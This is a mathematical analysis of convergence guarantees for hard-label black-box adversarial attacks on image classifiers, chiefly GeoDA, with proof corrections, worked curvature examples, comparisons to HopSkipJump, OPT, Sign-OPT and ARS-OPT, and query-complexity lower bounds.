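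The theorem's λ describes how quickly curvature errors shrink when the attacker knows each normal exactly. In the experiments, λ is instead a setting that controls how quickly the batches grow. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses it the same way, with a default of 0.6.

### One round, equal rounds or growing rounds

Rahmati and colleagues tested values of λ between 0 and 1 with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. As λ approaches 0, all the queries go into a single round, while λ = 1 makes every batch the same size. The perturbations were longest near both ends of this range. In a separate comparison over a wider range of budgets, the schedule with λ = 0.6 gave the shortest perturbations, followed by equal batches and then a single round.

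One large batch would be the best choice on a flat boundary. Since a single round performs poorly, the boundary must bend noticeably between the first crossing and the later ones, even for non-targeted attacks. Rahmati and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their error bound, in which part of the initial excess distance remains after one round even with unlimited queries.

Equal batches probably do worse because no round has enough queries for a good estimate. If every round uses 70 queries, as the rule for the first batch implies, the flat-boundary formula gives a crossing at about 58r each time. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the last batch of the growing schedule has about 330, which lowers the crossing to 27r. Equal batches would do less harm if the attacker combined estimates from several rounds.

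The distances at different budgets also suggest that repeated rounds help. On a flat boundary, the larger final batches would shorten the perturbation by a factor of about 2.1 when the budget rises from 1,000 to 5,000 queries, and 2.0 when it rises from 5,000 to 20,000. The reported median distance for ℓ2 attacks in all directions fell from 11.76 to 3.35 and then to 1.06, by factors of 3.5 and 3.2. Better estimates of a single fixed normal would not explain this drop, so some of the gain probably comes from sampling at boundary points closer to the image.

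These budgets are in some doubt because the paper's supplement lists the same three ResNet-50 distances under 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. One set of labels must be wrong. If the supplement were right, the attack would be at least twice as efficient as the main paper's budgets imply. However, the main paper's budgets are more likely to be correct because they match the reported numbers of rounds. With either set, the distances fall faster than the flat-boundary formula predicts.

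The supplement also reports median distances of 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87 for ResNet-101, a deeper network. These are 1.5 to 1.9 times the distances for ResNet-50. Rahmati and colleagues take the similar trend as a sign that low mean curvature is common to many networks, but two networks from the same family are limited evidence for that.

As the previous section described, sampling from the low-frequency subspace shortened the ℓ2 perturbations by about 27 per cent. Based on interpolation between the reported distances, an attacker without the subspace would need about 1,600 queries to find perturbations as small as the subspace attack finds with 1,000, and about 7,100 to match what it finds with 5,000.

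## What the convergence theorem proves when the normal is known exactly

Rahmati and colleagues prove a theorem about repeating the GeoDA loop. Let rₜ be the distance at which the search in round t crosses the decision boundary. If the boundary has bounded curvature and κr < 1, their Theorem 1 states that these distances approach the minimal distance r, with

lim (rₜ₊₁ − r)/(rₜ − r) = λ, where λ < 1.

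Once the attack is close to the minimal perturbation, each round multiplies the excess distance by about the same factor λ. The theorem assumes unlimited queries, so the attacker knows the exact normal at every boundary point. It covers only the ℓ2 norm, for which the search direction is the normal itself.

The theorem holds for attacks that start close enough to the nearest boundary point, although the published formula for λ is wrong. From other starting points, the attack can miss the adversarial region or converge to a more distant part of the boundary, even when κr < 1.

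### The proof on a circle

Rahmati and colleagues replace the boundary with a circle of radius R = 1/κ. If the boundary curves around the image, the image is inside the circle, at distance R − r from its centre. The best direction runs from the centre through the image to the nearest boundary point.

Let θₜ be the angle between the search direction in round t and the best direction. The search crosses the circle at the distance

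rₜ = −(R − r) cos θₜ + √((R − r)² cos² θₜ + 2Rr − r²).

This distance grows with θₜ, so the attacker gets closer by reducing the angle.

The next angle comes from the triangle formed by the centre, the image and the crossing point. The side from the centre to the crossing point has length R and lies opposite the angle at the image, which is 180° − θₜ. The side from the image to the crossing point has length rₜ and lies opposite the angle at the centre. The normal at the crossing point runs along the radius, and the next search runs parallel to it, so the angle at the centre equals θₜ₊₁. The law of sines then gives

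sin θₜ₊₁ = (rₜ/R) sin θₜ.

If rₜ is smaller than R, the angle shrinks. This shortens the distance, so the next angle shrinks by an even larger factor.

When the boundary bulges towards the image, the image is outside the circle, at a distance R + r from its centre. The law of sines gives the same equation for the size of the angle. But the normal now points from the crossing point towards the centre, so the next search lands on the other side of the best direction, and the attack zigzags towards the nearest point instead of approaching it from one side.

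The table shows both cases for R = 10 and r = 1, starting 60 degrees off the best direction. A minus sign marks the opposite side.

| Search | Boundary around the image: angle | Distance | Boundary bulging towards the image: angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60° | 1.765 | 60° | 2.459 |
| Round 1 | 8.8° | 1.0107 | −12.3° | 1.0259 |
| Round 2 | 0.9° | 1.0001 | 1.3° | 1.0003 |

Rahmati and colleagues work through the first case and give the second only a few lines. The table shows that in the second case rₜ increases with θₜ, so the distance falls as the attack approaches the best direction, but they write that rₜ decreases as θₜ grows. They also treat it as obvious that the angle shrinks every round, which is not always true for a sharper bulge.

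### The convergence rate

Close to the best direction, rₜ is almost equal to r, so each round multiplies the angle by about r/R = κr. For small angles in radians, the excess distance is

rₜ − r ≈ ½ r(1 − κr)θₜ²

when the boundary curves around the image. For a bulge, 1 + κr replaces 1 − κr. In both cases the excess is proportional to the square of the angle, so the rate is

λ = (κr)².

In the example, κr = 0.1, so each round should leave a hundredth of the excess. Between the first and second rounds, the excess falls from 0.0107 to 0.00011 when the boundary curves around the image, and from 0.0259 to 0.00026 when it bulges.

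The appendix to the GeoDA paper gives a different rate:

λ = r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)).

This formula seems to come from mixing the two cases. To calculate rₜ₊₁, Rahmati and colleagues place the image at a distance R − r from the centre, which is correct for a boundary that curves around the image. To find the angle with the law of cosines, they place it at R + r, which is correct for one that bulges towards the image. Using either distance in both steps gives (κr)². The terminology may have added to the confusion, because Fawzi and colleagues, whose distance formulas the proof uses, call a boundary convex when it bulges towards the image, while the GeoDA paper calls it convex when it curves around the image.

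| κr | Published λ | Recomputed λ | Rounds to cut the excess to a hundredth (recomputed λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.086 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.81 | 22 |

The two rates are close when κr is small. As κr approaches 1, the published rate falls towards zero, which would mean the attack converges faster as the boundary curves more sharply. The recomputed rate approaches 1, so convergence becomes very slow. At κr = 0.9, cutting the excess to a hundredth takes more than the 14 rounds GeoDA runs with 20,000 queries.

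In the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, Rahmati and colleagues state the same theorem without a formula for λ and leave the proof to the appendix. There seems to be no published correction. The error has little effect on the attack, because they chose λ = 0.6 by experiment when dividing up the queries. If 0.6 were the actual convergence rate, κr would be about 0.77.

### What the condition excludes

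As explained earlier, κr cannot exceed 1 at the nearest point of a boundary that curves around the image. If the boundary is a circle centred on the image, κr = 1 and every boundary point is equally far from the image, so the attacker cannot find a smaller perturbation.

When the boundary is a circle around the image, the attack converges from every starting direction except the one pointing directly away from the nearest boundary point. With R = 10 and r = 1, starting 150 degrees from the best direction gives angles of 123, 74 and 14 degrees in the next three rounds. Rahmati and colleagues also assume that tan²θₜ ≤ 0.2R/r in this case, which would limit the starting angle to about 55 degrees. They take this limit from Fawzi and colleagues, who need it only for a bulge.

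The condition κr < 1 therefore matters at the nearest point only when the boundary bulges towards the image. It rules out an adversarial region that is narrow compared with its distance from the image. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is 2 units from the image, so κr = 2. If the first search is 5 degrees off the best direction, it hits the ball at a distance of 2.02. The next search follows the normal at that point, which is 10 degrees off on the other side, and hits the ball at 2.10. The third search is 22 degrees off and misses, because the ball extends only 19.5 degrees to either side of the best direction.

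Exact normals do not help here because the normal on a sharply curved surface changes too quickly from one point to the next. Near the best direction, each round doubles the angular error, so the attacker stays at the nearest point only if it starts exactly there.

#### A condition on the starting angle

Even for a single ball, κr < 1 does not ensure convergence. The angle shrinks only if rₜ is smaller than R, and a wide first search can cross the surface farther away than that. The limiting angle satisfies

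cos θ = (1 + κr)/2.

At exactly this angle, the crossing distance equals R and the search alternates between two points forever. The search converges if it starts from a smaller angle, but drifts outwards from a larger one until it misses the boundary.

| κr | Searches that hit the ball | Searches that converge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | within 65° | all that hit |
| 0.5 | within 41.8° | within 41.4° |
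| 0.7 | within 36° | within 32° |
| 0.9 | within 32° | within 18° |

Up to κr = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, every search that hits the ball converges. Above this value, some starting points fail. For example, with R = 1 and r = 0.9, a start at 25 degrees leads to angles of 28 and then 36 degrees, and the last search misses. This start fails even though it satisfies both κr < 1 and the limit on tan²θ.

The theorem is still useful when the boundary bulges only gently. At κr = 0.1, an attacker with exact normals can start from any point on the visible side of the ball and reach almost the minimal distance in two rounds. The starting point matters much more when κr is close to 1, where convergence is also slowest.

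### The largest curvature, not the mean

A circle has one curvature, while the boundary of a classifier for 224 × 224 colour images has 150,527 principal curvatures. To extend the calculation, we can split the error in the search direction into one component for each principal direction. Let eᵢ be the distance the search moves along direction i for each unit it moves towards the boundary.

Near the best direction, the search crosses the boundary about r eᵢ to the side of the nearest point. Over that distance, a curvature of κᵢ turns the normal by κᵢr eᵢ. The next search follows this normal, so its error is

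eᵢ(next) ≈ ±κᵢr eᵢ.

The sign is plus where the boundary curves around the image and minus where it bulges. Each component therefore shrinks or grows at its own rate. The table follows three components that all start at 0.1:

| Search | Flat direction | Curves around the image, κᵢr = 0.1 | Bulges, κᵢr = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
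| Round 3 | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.051 |

The error along the flat direction disappears in one round because the normal does not turn as the point moves in that direction. After a few rounds, almost all the remaining error lies along the most curved direction. The excess distance depends on the squares of the error's components, so its long-run rate is the square of the largest |κᵢ|r. The only exception is a start with no error along the most curved direction.

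The ball-based κ of Fawzi and colleagues is at least as large as every principal curvature at the nearest point. If κr < 1, all the components shrink once the attack is close enough, and λ is at most (κr)². Convergence may be much faster than this bound, because κ also depends on the sharpest bend elsewhere on the boundary, which may be far from the attacker's path.

The mean curvature gives no such guarantee. Suppose r = 1 and the boundary bulges with a curvature of 2 in one direction, curves around the image with a curvature of 0.5 in four others, and is flat in the rest, so its mean curvature is zero. The errors in the four directions halve each round, but the error along the bulge doubles, so the attack moves away from the nearest point.

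Having many flat directions only delays this failure. If the initial error is spread evenly over all 150,527 directions, the component along the bulge is about 1/388 of the total. After doubling nine times, it would be larger than the entire initial error. GeoDA uses ten rounds with a budget of 5,000 queries, so the failure could appear within an ordinary attack if the attacker knew the normals exactly.

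The small mean curvature that GeoDA assumes therefore helps the attacker estimate the normal, but it does not ensure that the search converges. Convergence requires every principal curvature at the nearest point to be small compared with 1/r. The decision boundaries of LeNet and NiN could have a small mean curvature and still fail this requirement, because most of their principal curvatures were near zero but a few were large.

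#### The same problem in structural engineering

Structural engineers also look for the nearest point on a surface. They describe uncertain loads and material strengths as coordinates, rescaled so that combinations farther from the origin are less likely. A surface separates the combinations that a structure survives from those that make it fail. The point on this surface nearest the origin, which engineers call the design point, represents the most likely failure.

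A standard way to find this point is the HL-RF algorithm, which takes its next direction from the gradient at the current point, much as GeoDA does. Gong and Yi (2011) report in *A robust iterative algorithm for structural reliability analysis* that HL-RF may not converge if the surface is highly nonlinear at the design point, and they introduce a new step length to control this. Meng, Li and colleagues (2017) describe in *A new directional stability transformation method of chaos control* how it can oscillate periodically or behave chaotically on nonlinear surfaces.

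These failures fit the calculation for a bulge with κᵢr above 1, where each step overshoots to the other side by more than the last. HL-RF moves to a point on the tangent plane without searching for the real surface, so it cannot stop because a search failed to find the surface, and it may keep jumping around it.

*Efficient Algorithm for Second‐Order Reliability Analysis* describes a related iteration that computes the principal curvatures at the design point from gradients, without second derivatives. It finds them in decreasing order of absolute size, which is also their order of importance to GeoDA's convergence, because the component with the largest curvature disappears last.

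### Stopping at the wrong boundary

The calculation for many dimensions describes what happens near the nearest point, but it does not show that the attack gets there. This question does not arise in the proof, which treats the entire boundary as one circle.

Fawzi and colleagues also replace the boundary with balls, but only to bound the distance to it in a given direction. GeoDA also depends on the normal at each crossing point, and a ball that touches the boundary only at its nearest point does not determine the normal anywhere else.

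Two flat boundaries are enough to show the problem. Suppose the image lies between two parallel hyperplanes, 1 unit from the left one and 1.5 units from the right one, and the classifier mislabels everything beyond either hyperplane. If the first crossing is on the right, the normal there points to the right, and the next search reaches the right hyperplane at a distance of 1.5. Every later search repeats this one. The excess distance stays at 0.5, so the ratio in Theorem 1 is 1, not less than 1.

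The example satisfies the theorem's condition. Both boundaries have zero curvature, but the ball-based κ is 0.8 because a ball between the hyperplanes can have a radius of at most 1.25, and κr is also 0.8. If the two hyperplanes border different wrong classes and we measure each pair of classes separately, as Fawzi and colleagues do, then κ = 0.

Moving the right-hand hyperplane farther away makes the attack's result worse while making κr smaller. At a distance of 100, the largest ball between the hyperplanes has a radius of 50.5, so κr is about 0.02. An attack that starts on the right still stays there, and its perturbation is 100 times the minimum.

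Unlucky starts are common in this example. A random direction from the image heads right half the time, however far away the right-hand hyperplane is. Four independent starts would all head right one time in 16, but each extra start uses part of the query budget.

The two boundaries do not have to be on opposite sides of the image. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes a structure in which one component fails when the first coordinate exceeds 5 and the other fails when the second coordinate falls below −4. The nearest failure is 4 units from the origin. A GeoDA search that starts on the first boundary, say at (5, −3), moves to (5, 0) and stays there, 5 units from the origin.

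The paper notes that algorithms for finding the nearest point must be run from several starting points to find all the points at the minimal distance. It also tests subset simulation, a sampling method that approaches the failure region in stages. With one formulation of the problem, the samples gathered around (5, 0), and the estimated failure probability was about 110 times too small.

#### Local and global minima

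The point (5, 0) is a local minimum, so no nearby boundary point is closer to the origin. The global minimum, the closest point on the whole boundary, defines the minimal perturbation. With exact normals, GeoDA stops moving wherever the line from the image meets the boundary at a right angle. The curvatures determine whether the attack returns to that point after a small displacement.

A GeoDA attack that has stopped improving has therefore found at most a local minimum. The distance it returns is an upper bound on r, and more queries for the same normal may not reduce it. An evaluator who treats this distance as r could conclude that a classifier is more robust than it is.

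Trained networks probably have several local minima near an image, since Brendel and colleagues' repeated attacks on one image ended at two different perturbations. The perpendicular crossings that Paiton and colleagues found are weaker evidence, because their search restricted the allowed directions and the crossings may not be local minima of the whole boundary.

Sun also reports that searching for the closest point in each two-dimensional slice sometimes led to a local minimum and slowed later progress. This attack follows a different search path from GeoDA's, but it also has to choose each step from a small part of the boundary. None of these results shows how often GeoDA stops at the wrong local minimum, or how much longer its perturbations are when it does. Brendel and colleagues found similar lengths, which suggests that the extra length may often be small.

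### Comparing the condition with measurements

Sun's curvature estimates for ImageNet give a rough test of κr < 1. They measure only how strongly the boundary bulges towards the image, the case where the condition matters. If the reported logarithms are natural, the average κ̂ was between 0.4 and 1.1 for non-targeted attacks and between 9 and 26 for targeted ones.

However, κ̂ uses the attacker's current distance D instead of r. If the curvature is the same at both points, the condition holds whenever κ̂ is below 1. It may also hold when κ̂ is above 1, because r can be much smaller than D.

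We can remove D by using the earlier curvatures. For non-targeted attacks, the curvature was about 0.08 at a distance of 15, so κr would be below 1 for any r below about 12. GeoDA's median distance on a ResNet-50 was about 1 after 20,000 queries, and r cannot be larger than the distance the attack has reached. The typical non-targeted attack therefore satisfies the condition easily, unless the boundary is much more curved near its closest point or the two studies scale pixel values very differently.

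For targeted attacks, the curvature was about 0.75 at distances of 15 to 35, so the condition requires r below about 1.3. At distances under 10, the average κ̂ of 9.3 suggests a curvature of about 1.9, which lowers the limit to about 0.5. Sun does not report the minimal targeted distances, so we cannot tell how many images meet this limit. The limit is much stricter than the non-targeted one, which is a good reason not to apply GeoDA's theorem to targeted attacks.

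The average can also satisfy the condition when some images do not. Sun found that log κ̂ had a standard deviation of about 1.1 in a test of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. If log κ̂ varies as much for the non-targeted ImageNet estimates at distances under 10 and follows a bell curve, about 27 per cent of those estimates exceed 1, even though the typical value is 0.5. Some of this variation is measurement error, so the true share could be smaller.

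Each estimate also describes the boundary in only one plane. A sharp bulge outside that plane would not affect κ̂ but could still make the attack diverge, because convergence depends on the largest κᵢr among all principal directions. Each plane contains the attacker's estimated normal, so it shows the part of the boundary that the current step crosses. It is less informative about components that start small and grow over later rounds.

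## What the guarantees say when queries are limited

Theorem 2 of the GeoDA paper extends the convergence result to an attacker with a limited number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues state that, after T rounds, the distance found, r̂, satisfies

λ^T (r₀ − r) − e ≤ r̂ − r ≤ λ^T (r₀ − r) + e,

where r₀ is the distance to the first crossing. The error e is the sum that GeoDA's query schedule minimises. It is proportional to a constant γ, which is √N times Lemma 2's limit on the error of an average over N displacements.

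The first term, λ^T (r₀ − r), comes from the boundary's curvature and shrinks with every round. The second, e, comes from errors in the estimated normals and shrinks only if the attacker makes more queries per round.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, the second term is too large to guarantee anything useful. With displacements of σ = 1, the constant γ is at least √d, or about 388. Rahmati and colleagues use γ/√N as the bound on the distance between the estimated and true unit normals. If all 20,000 queries go into one batch, this bound is at least 2.7. Two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the bound doesn't rule out any estimate.

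GeoDA's actual schedule splits the queries between rounds, which makes the limit larger. With λ = 0.6 and every exact-normal distance rᵢ set to its smallest possible value, r, the error e is about 64r for 1,000 queries in total, 34r for 5,000 and 17r for 20,000. At 20,000 queries, the curvature term is only about 0.3r, even if the first crossing is 388r away.

### From an error in direction to an error in distance

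The proof of Theorem 2 also contains two mistakes. The first is that Rahmati and colleagues apply Lemma 2's limit directly to the unit vector ŵ. Lemma 2 limits the error in the average displacement μ̄, before the attacker rescales it to length one. The error in direction depends on the size of that error relative to the length of μ̄. On a flat boundary, halving every displacement halves both and leaves the direction of μ̄ unchanged. Applying the limit to ŵ ignores this, so a smaller σ would seem to give a better estimate from exactly the same labels.

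The second mistake is in the step from direction to distance, where the proof sets

r̂ₜ = rₜ‖ŵ‖.

Since ŵ has length one, this makes r̂ₜ equal to rₜ, no matter how wrong the estimated direction is. On a flat boundary, the correct relation is r̂ₜ = rₜ/cos φ, where φ is the angle between the estimated and true normals.

As a result, the theorem can fail even on a flat boundary. With one batch of 1,000 queries, it limits the excess distance to 12.3r, but the formula for the expected angle gives a typical excess of 14.4r. The typical excess is above the theorem's limit for any single batch of fewer than about 12,000 queries.

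Lemma 2 itself gives a valid guarantee for a flat boundary. The expected average has length 0.80, so if the error in μ̄ is at most ε, sin φ is at most ε/0.80. This limits the distance whenever ε is below 0.80. The table compares this limit with Theorem 2's limit and with the expected distance, for a single batch and δ = 0.05. The subspace has 9,408 dimensions, and the normal's projection onto it has length ρ = 0.5, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

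| Directions sampled | Queries | Theorem 2's limit | Corrected limit | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 13r | none | 15r |
| All | 20,000 | 3.8r | none | 3.6r |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.39r | 1.15r | 1.11r |
| Subspace | 1,000 | 4.1r | none | 7.9r |
| Subspace | 20,000 | 1.7r | 4.2r | 2.6r |
| Subspace | 1,000,000 | 1.1r | 2.02r | 2.02r |

With sampling from the subspace, the corrected limit starts to apply at about 15,500 queries instead of 240,000, which is within the budget of a real attack. However, the limit cannot fall below 2r, because the subspace leaves out part of the normal, so Theorem 2's limits of 1.7r and 1.1r are impossible.

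The proof also assumes that the curvature error shrinks by a factor of λ in every round. That rate holds only close to the nearest boundary point, but an estimate of the normal from a few thousand queries is still off by about 80 degrees. Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes the limit of many rounds, and add that it also holds for a limited number of rounds in their simulations.

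These mistakes affect the query schedule less, because it depends only on how quickly the error falls as a batch grows. At GeoDA's budgets, the expected distance on a flat boundary falls roughly as 1/√N, as the proof assumes. With very large batches, the excess falls as 1/N, and the same optimisation would make each batch 1.29 times as large as the previous one, rather than 1.41.

### What other attacks guarantee

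HopSkipJump's convergence theorem, like GeoDA's first theorem, assumes that the attacker knows the exact normal. Three other attacks have guarantees that account for the attacker seeing only labels. They treat the distance to the boundary as a function of direction, g(θ), and search for the direction that makes it smallest. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le et al., 2018) introduced this approach with an attack called OPT. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh et al., 2019) reduced the number of queries it needs, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2025) added momentum in an attack called ARS-OPT.

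| Attack | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers | Growth with dimension d |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Exact normal, smooth score gap | The line from the image approaches a right angle with the boundary | Does not include the cost of estimating the normal |
| OPT | g has a gradient that changes gradually | The average squared gradient of g falls to δ² | About d/δ² steps |
| Sign-OPT | As for OPT, with a bounded gradient and symmetric noise | The expected gradient of g falls to about √(d/T) + d/√Q | About d/δ² steps of d²/δ² queries each |
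| ARS-OPT (idealised) | g is smooth and convex | The excess distance falls as 1/T² | Queries proportional to d |

Here T is the number of steps, Q is the number of queries per step, and δ is the target size of the gradient. Only the ARS-OPT theorem guarantees the minimal perturbation. The others guarantee a stationary point, where the line from the image meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only a local minimum. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack that starts from an arbitrary photograph can get trapped in a bad one.

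#### HopSkipJump

Theorem 1 of the HopSkipJump paper assumes that the score gap's gradient changes gradually and is never zero on the boundary. If the step along the normal in round t is t^(−q) times the current distance to the original input, with q between ½ and 1, then one minus the cosine of the angle between the normal and the line from the original input to the current boundary point falls at least as fast as t^(q−1).

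The best possible rate is therefore close to 1/√t, which is much slower than GeoDA's constant-factor improvement per round. But the theorem does not require κr < 1. The steps get smaller over time, so the attack can settle at the nearest point of a sharp bulge where GeoDA would overshoot.

The published proof doesn't quite establish this rate for every round. It shows that a series has a finite sum, but this doesn't guarantee that the terms fall faster than 1/t, as the proof assumes. The finite sum does imply that the best angle found in the first t rounds shrinks at the stated rate. The attack uses q = ½, just outside the range that the theorem covers. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this choice worked better than a faster decay or constant steps.

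Chen and colleagues also write that the number of queries depends only logarithmically on the dimension, but this applies only to the binary search. Their batches for estimating the normal start at 100 queries and grow as √t, regardless of dimension. On a flat boundary, keeping the estimate within 60 degrees of the normal would take about 79,000 queries per round for a 224 × 224 colour image. Their theorems bound the bias of the estimate and compare its variance with and without the subtracted average, but they do not give a convergence rate for the complete attack.

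#### OPT and Sign-OPT

OPT measures g(θ) by binary search, changes the direction slightly, and measures again. The difference gives the slope along that change, and OPT averages 20 such slopes to estimate the gradient. Its theorem allows for a small error in each measured distance, proportional to δ³/d if the attacker uses the largest permitted change of direction. The number of steps is about d/δ² if g is smooth and d²/δ³ if g is continuous but has sharp corners. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of steps grows by a factor of 49 if g is smooth and about 2,400 if it has corners.

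Sign-OPT replaces most of these measurements with single queries. Suppose the boundary is 5 units away in the current direction. The attacker queries the point 5 units away in a slightly different direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if the label is unchanged, the boundary is farther away. The attacker repeats this with other random changes in direction, gives each change a plus or minus sign according to the label, and averages them to find a direction for the next step, much as GeoDA estimates a normal to the boundary.

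The Sign-OPT theorem has the same structure as GeoDA's Theorem 2. One term shrinks with more steps, while the other, d/√Q, shrinks only as the number of queries per step, Q, increases. If we set the unknown constants to 1, reducing d/√Q to 1 would take d² queries per step, or about 23 billion, while Sign-OPT typically uses 200.

These guarantees predict performance poorly. Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, including OPT, although its bound grows much faster with dimension. Chen and colleagues compared OPT with two attacks that have no convergence rate for estimated normals. After 20,000 non-targeted queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance was 5.26 for OPT, 2.71 for the Boundary Attack and 0.84 for HopSkipJump.

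#### Accelerated ray search

ARS-OPT keeps a running total of past steps and estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. Xu and colleagues prove that the excess distance falls as 1/T² in an idealised version of the method, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The bound also depends on the number of queries divided by d, so a larger image needs proportionally more queries before the faster rate helps.

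The assumption that g is convex is a more serious problem, because no useful distance function can be convex. Convexity means the value halfway between two inputs is never above the average of their values. For a flat boundary one unit away along the first axis, g is 5/3 at θ = (3, 4) and 1 at θ = (1, 0), so the average is 1.33. At the midpoint, (2, 2), g is 1.41, which is above that average.

This happens with other boundaries too. Since g depends only on direction, it stays constant when θ gets longer. A smooth function with this property can be convex near a point only if its gradient there is zero, in which case the point is already a local minimum. The theorem would need to fix the length or one component of θ to avoid this.

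Acceleration helped in some experiments. In non-targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries, replacing Sign-OPT with ARS-OPT lowered the mean ℓ2 distance from 9.90 to 7.21 on a Swin Transformer but raised it from 8.79 to 9.30 on Inception-v4. Sampling from a 9,408-dimensional subspace had a larger effect, reducing ARS-OPT's distances to 3.99 on the Swin Transformer and 3.92 on Inception-v4.

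#### Searching for signs

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study attacks that change every colour value by the same amount and choose only whether to raise or lower it. Their guarantees concern the sign of the loss gradient at each value, not the minimal perturbation. On a flat boundary, choosing the right signs for the changes would also give the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation.

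Their first theorem gives a number of random sign patterns sufficient to include one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ. This number grows exponentially with dζ². For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound gives about 15 trillion patterns for a 50 per cent chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1. (The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is about 195, but the formula gives 1.5 × 10¹³.) A bell-curve approximation suggests that about 50 million would be enough.

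By comparison, GeoDA needs only about 49 queries to produce an estimate whose cosine with the normal of a flat CIFAR-10 boundary is 0.1. It needs so few because averaging uses a little information from every random displacement, whereas a search for the best pattern keeps only one. Liu and colleagues recognise that purely random search is impractical, so their attack starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies, then flips groups of neighbouring signs together.

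### When distance changes smoothly with direction

The smoothness that OPT and Sign-OPT assume is related to curvature, but it is a different condition. Suppose θ has length one and the line in that direction meets the boundary at an angle φ to the normal. The gradient of g then has length

‖∇g‖ = g tan φ.

It is zero when the line meets the boundary at a right angle, and it grows without limit as the line becomes parallel to the boundary. Near the nearest point, the second derivative of g along a principal direction is r(1 − κᵢr) if the boundary curves around the image. If the boundary bulges towards the image, the second derivative is r(1 + κᵢr), so a sharper bulge makes g steeper but leaves it smooth.

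When the normal is exact, GeoDA's next direction is the same as the one from a gradient step on OPT's objective g with step size 1/g(θ). On a flat boundary, this step reaches the nearest point. On a bulge with κᵢr above 1, the step is more than twice as long as it should be, so the attack lands on the other side of the nearest point, farther away than it started. A smaller step would still converge, so limits on curvature such as κr < 1 come from GeoDA's step length, not from the problem itself.

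#### Rays that graze the boundary

A boundary with low curvature everywhere can still give a distance function g that isn't smooth. In the earlier example, the adversarial region is a ball of radius 10 whose nearest point is 1 unit from the image. The gradient of g is 0.8 at 30 degrees from the best direction, 7.7 at 60 degrees and 49 at 65 degrees. At about 65.4 degrees, the ray is tangent to the ball, touching it 4.6 units from the image. At wider angles the ray misses the ball, and g jumps to the distance of whatever boundary lies behind it, or to infinity if there is none.

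g is discontinuous at such a jump, so neither version of OPT's theorem applies. Cheng and colleagues claim only that g is "usually continuous". Junctions between rival classes cause a milder problem, since g is continuous there but its gradient changes abruptly. The creases in a ReLU network's boundary have the same effect on a much smaller scale.

Even when the boundary is flat, g is far from smooth in most directions. Its second derivative is r at the nearest point, but about 117 million times larger at a typical random crossing, 388r away. A theorem with one smoothness constant for the whole search has to use the larger value, so it must assume tiny steps throughout. OPT and Sign-OPT choose each step by trying several lengths, so in practice they can take much longer steps where g is smoother.

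### How many queries any attack needs

The guarantees so far are upper bounds, which show that a certain number of queries is enough for a particular attack. A lower bound shows that every attack needs at least a certain number. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) give a lower bound on the queries an adversary needs to find adversarial examples reliably, based on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries. Entropy measures uncertainty, so an attacker needs more queries when the boundary could have many different shapes.

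A simple counting argument gives concrete numbers for a flat boundary. Each query tells the attacker which side of the boundary a point is on, which is at most one bit. After N queries, there are at most 2^N possible sets of answers, and so at most 2^N directions the attacker could choose. If the normal is equally likely to point anywhere, a direction has a cosine of at least c with it for a fraction of at most about (1 − c²)^(d/2) of all normals. To succeed at least half the time, the attacker therefore needs roughly

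N ≥ −(d/2) log₂(1 − c²).

On a flat boundary, reaching a distance of 2r requires c = 0.5. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the numbers are:

| Distance to reach | Minimum queries for any attack | Queries with GeoDA's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10r | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 5r | 4,400 | 9,900 |
| 2r | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| 1.1r | 190,000 | 1,130,000 |

A label-only attack that knows nothing about the normal in advance cannot reliably get within twice the minimal distance in 20,000 queries. At a typical budget, using the labels more efficiently could save at most a little over half of GeoDA's queries. Larger savings require knowing which normals are likely, for example that they tend to contain low-frequency patterns. If the search is restricted to a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, the minimum number of queries needed to get within 60 degrees of the normal's projection onto it falls to about 2,000.

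GeoDA has more room for improvement when the attacker wants a very accurate direction. It draws all the displacements in a batch without using the earlier labels, but an attacker could use them to choose more informative queries. In Sign-OPT, Cheng and colleagues tried a different improvement. They looked for a direction consistent with every label instead of averaging, and this performed about as well as averaging did.

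The counting argument does not apply to an attacker who already knows something about the target, for example from a similar network. It also allows for boundaries that happen to favor the attacker, so it does not show that every image is hard to attack.

### Noisy labels, rounded pixels and inexact searches

All these guarantees assume that the same image always gets the same label. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results showed, averaging many displacements tolerates some wrong labels, but binary search does not. If each label has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all the labels in HopSkipJump's 26-step search are correct only 26 per cent of the time. A wrong label in the last few steps hardly matters, but one in the first five can put the boundary point far from its true position, and the chance of at least one error in those five steps is 23 per cent.

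Making each query three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of a perfect search to 83 per cent, but triples the number of queries. This works only if the errors are independent. It would fail against a defence that always returns the same wrong label for a given image, although the attacker could query slightly different images instead.

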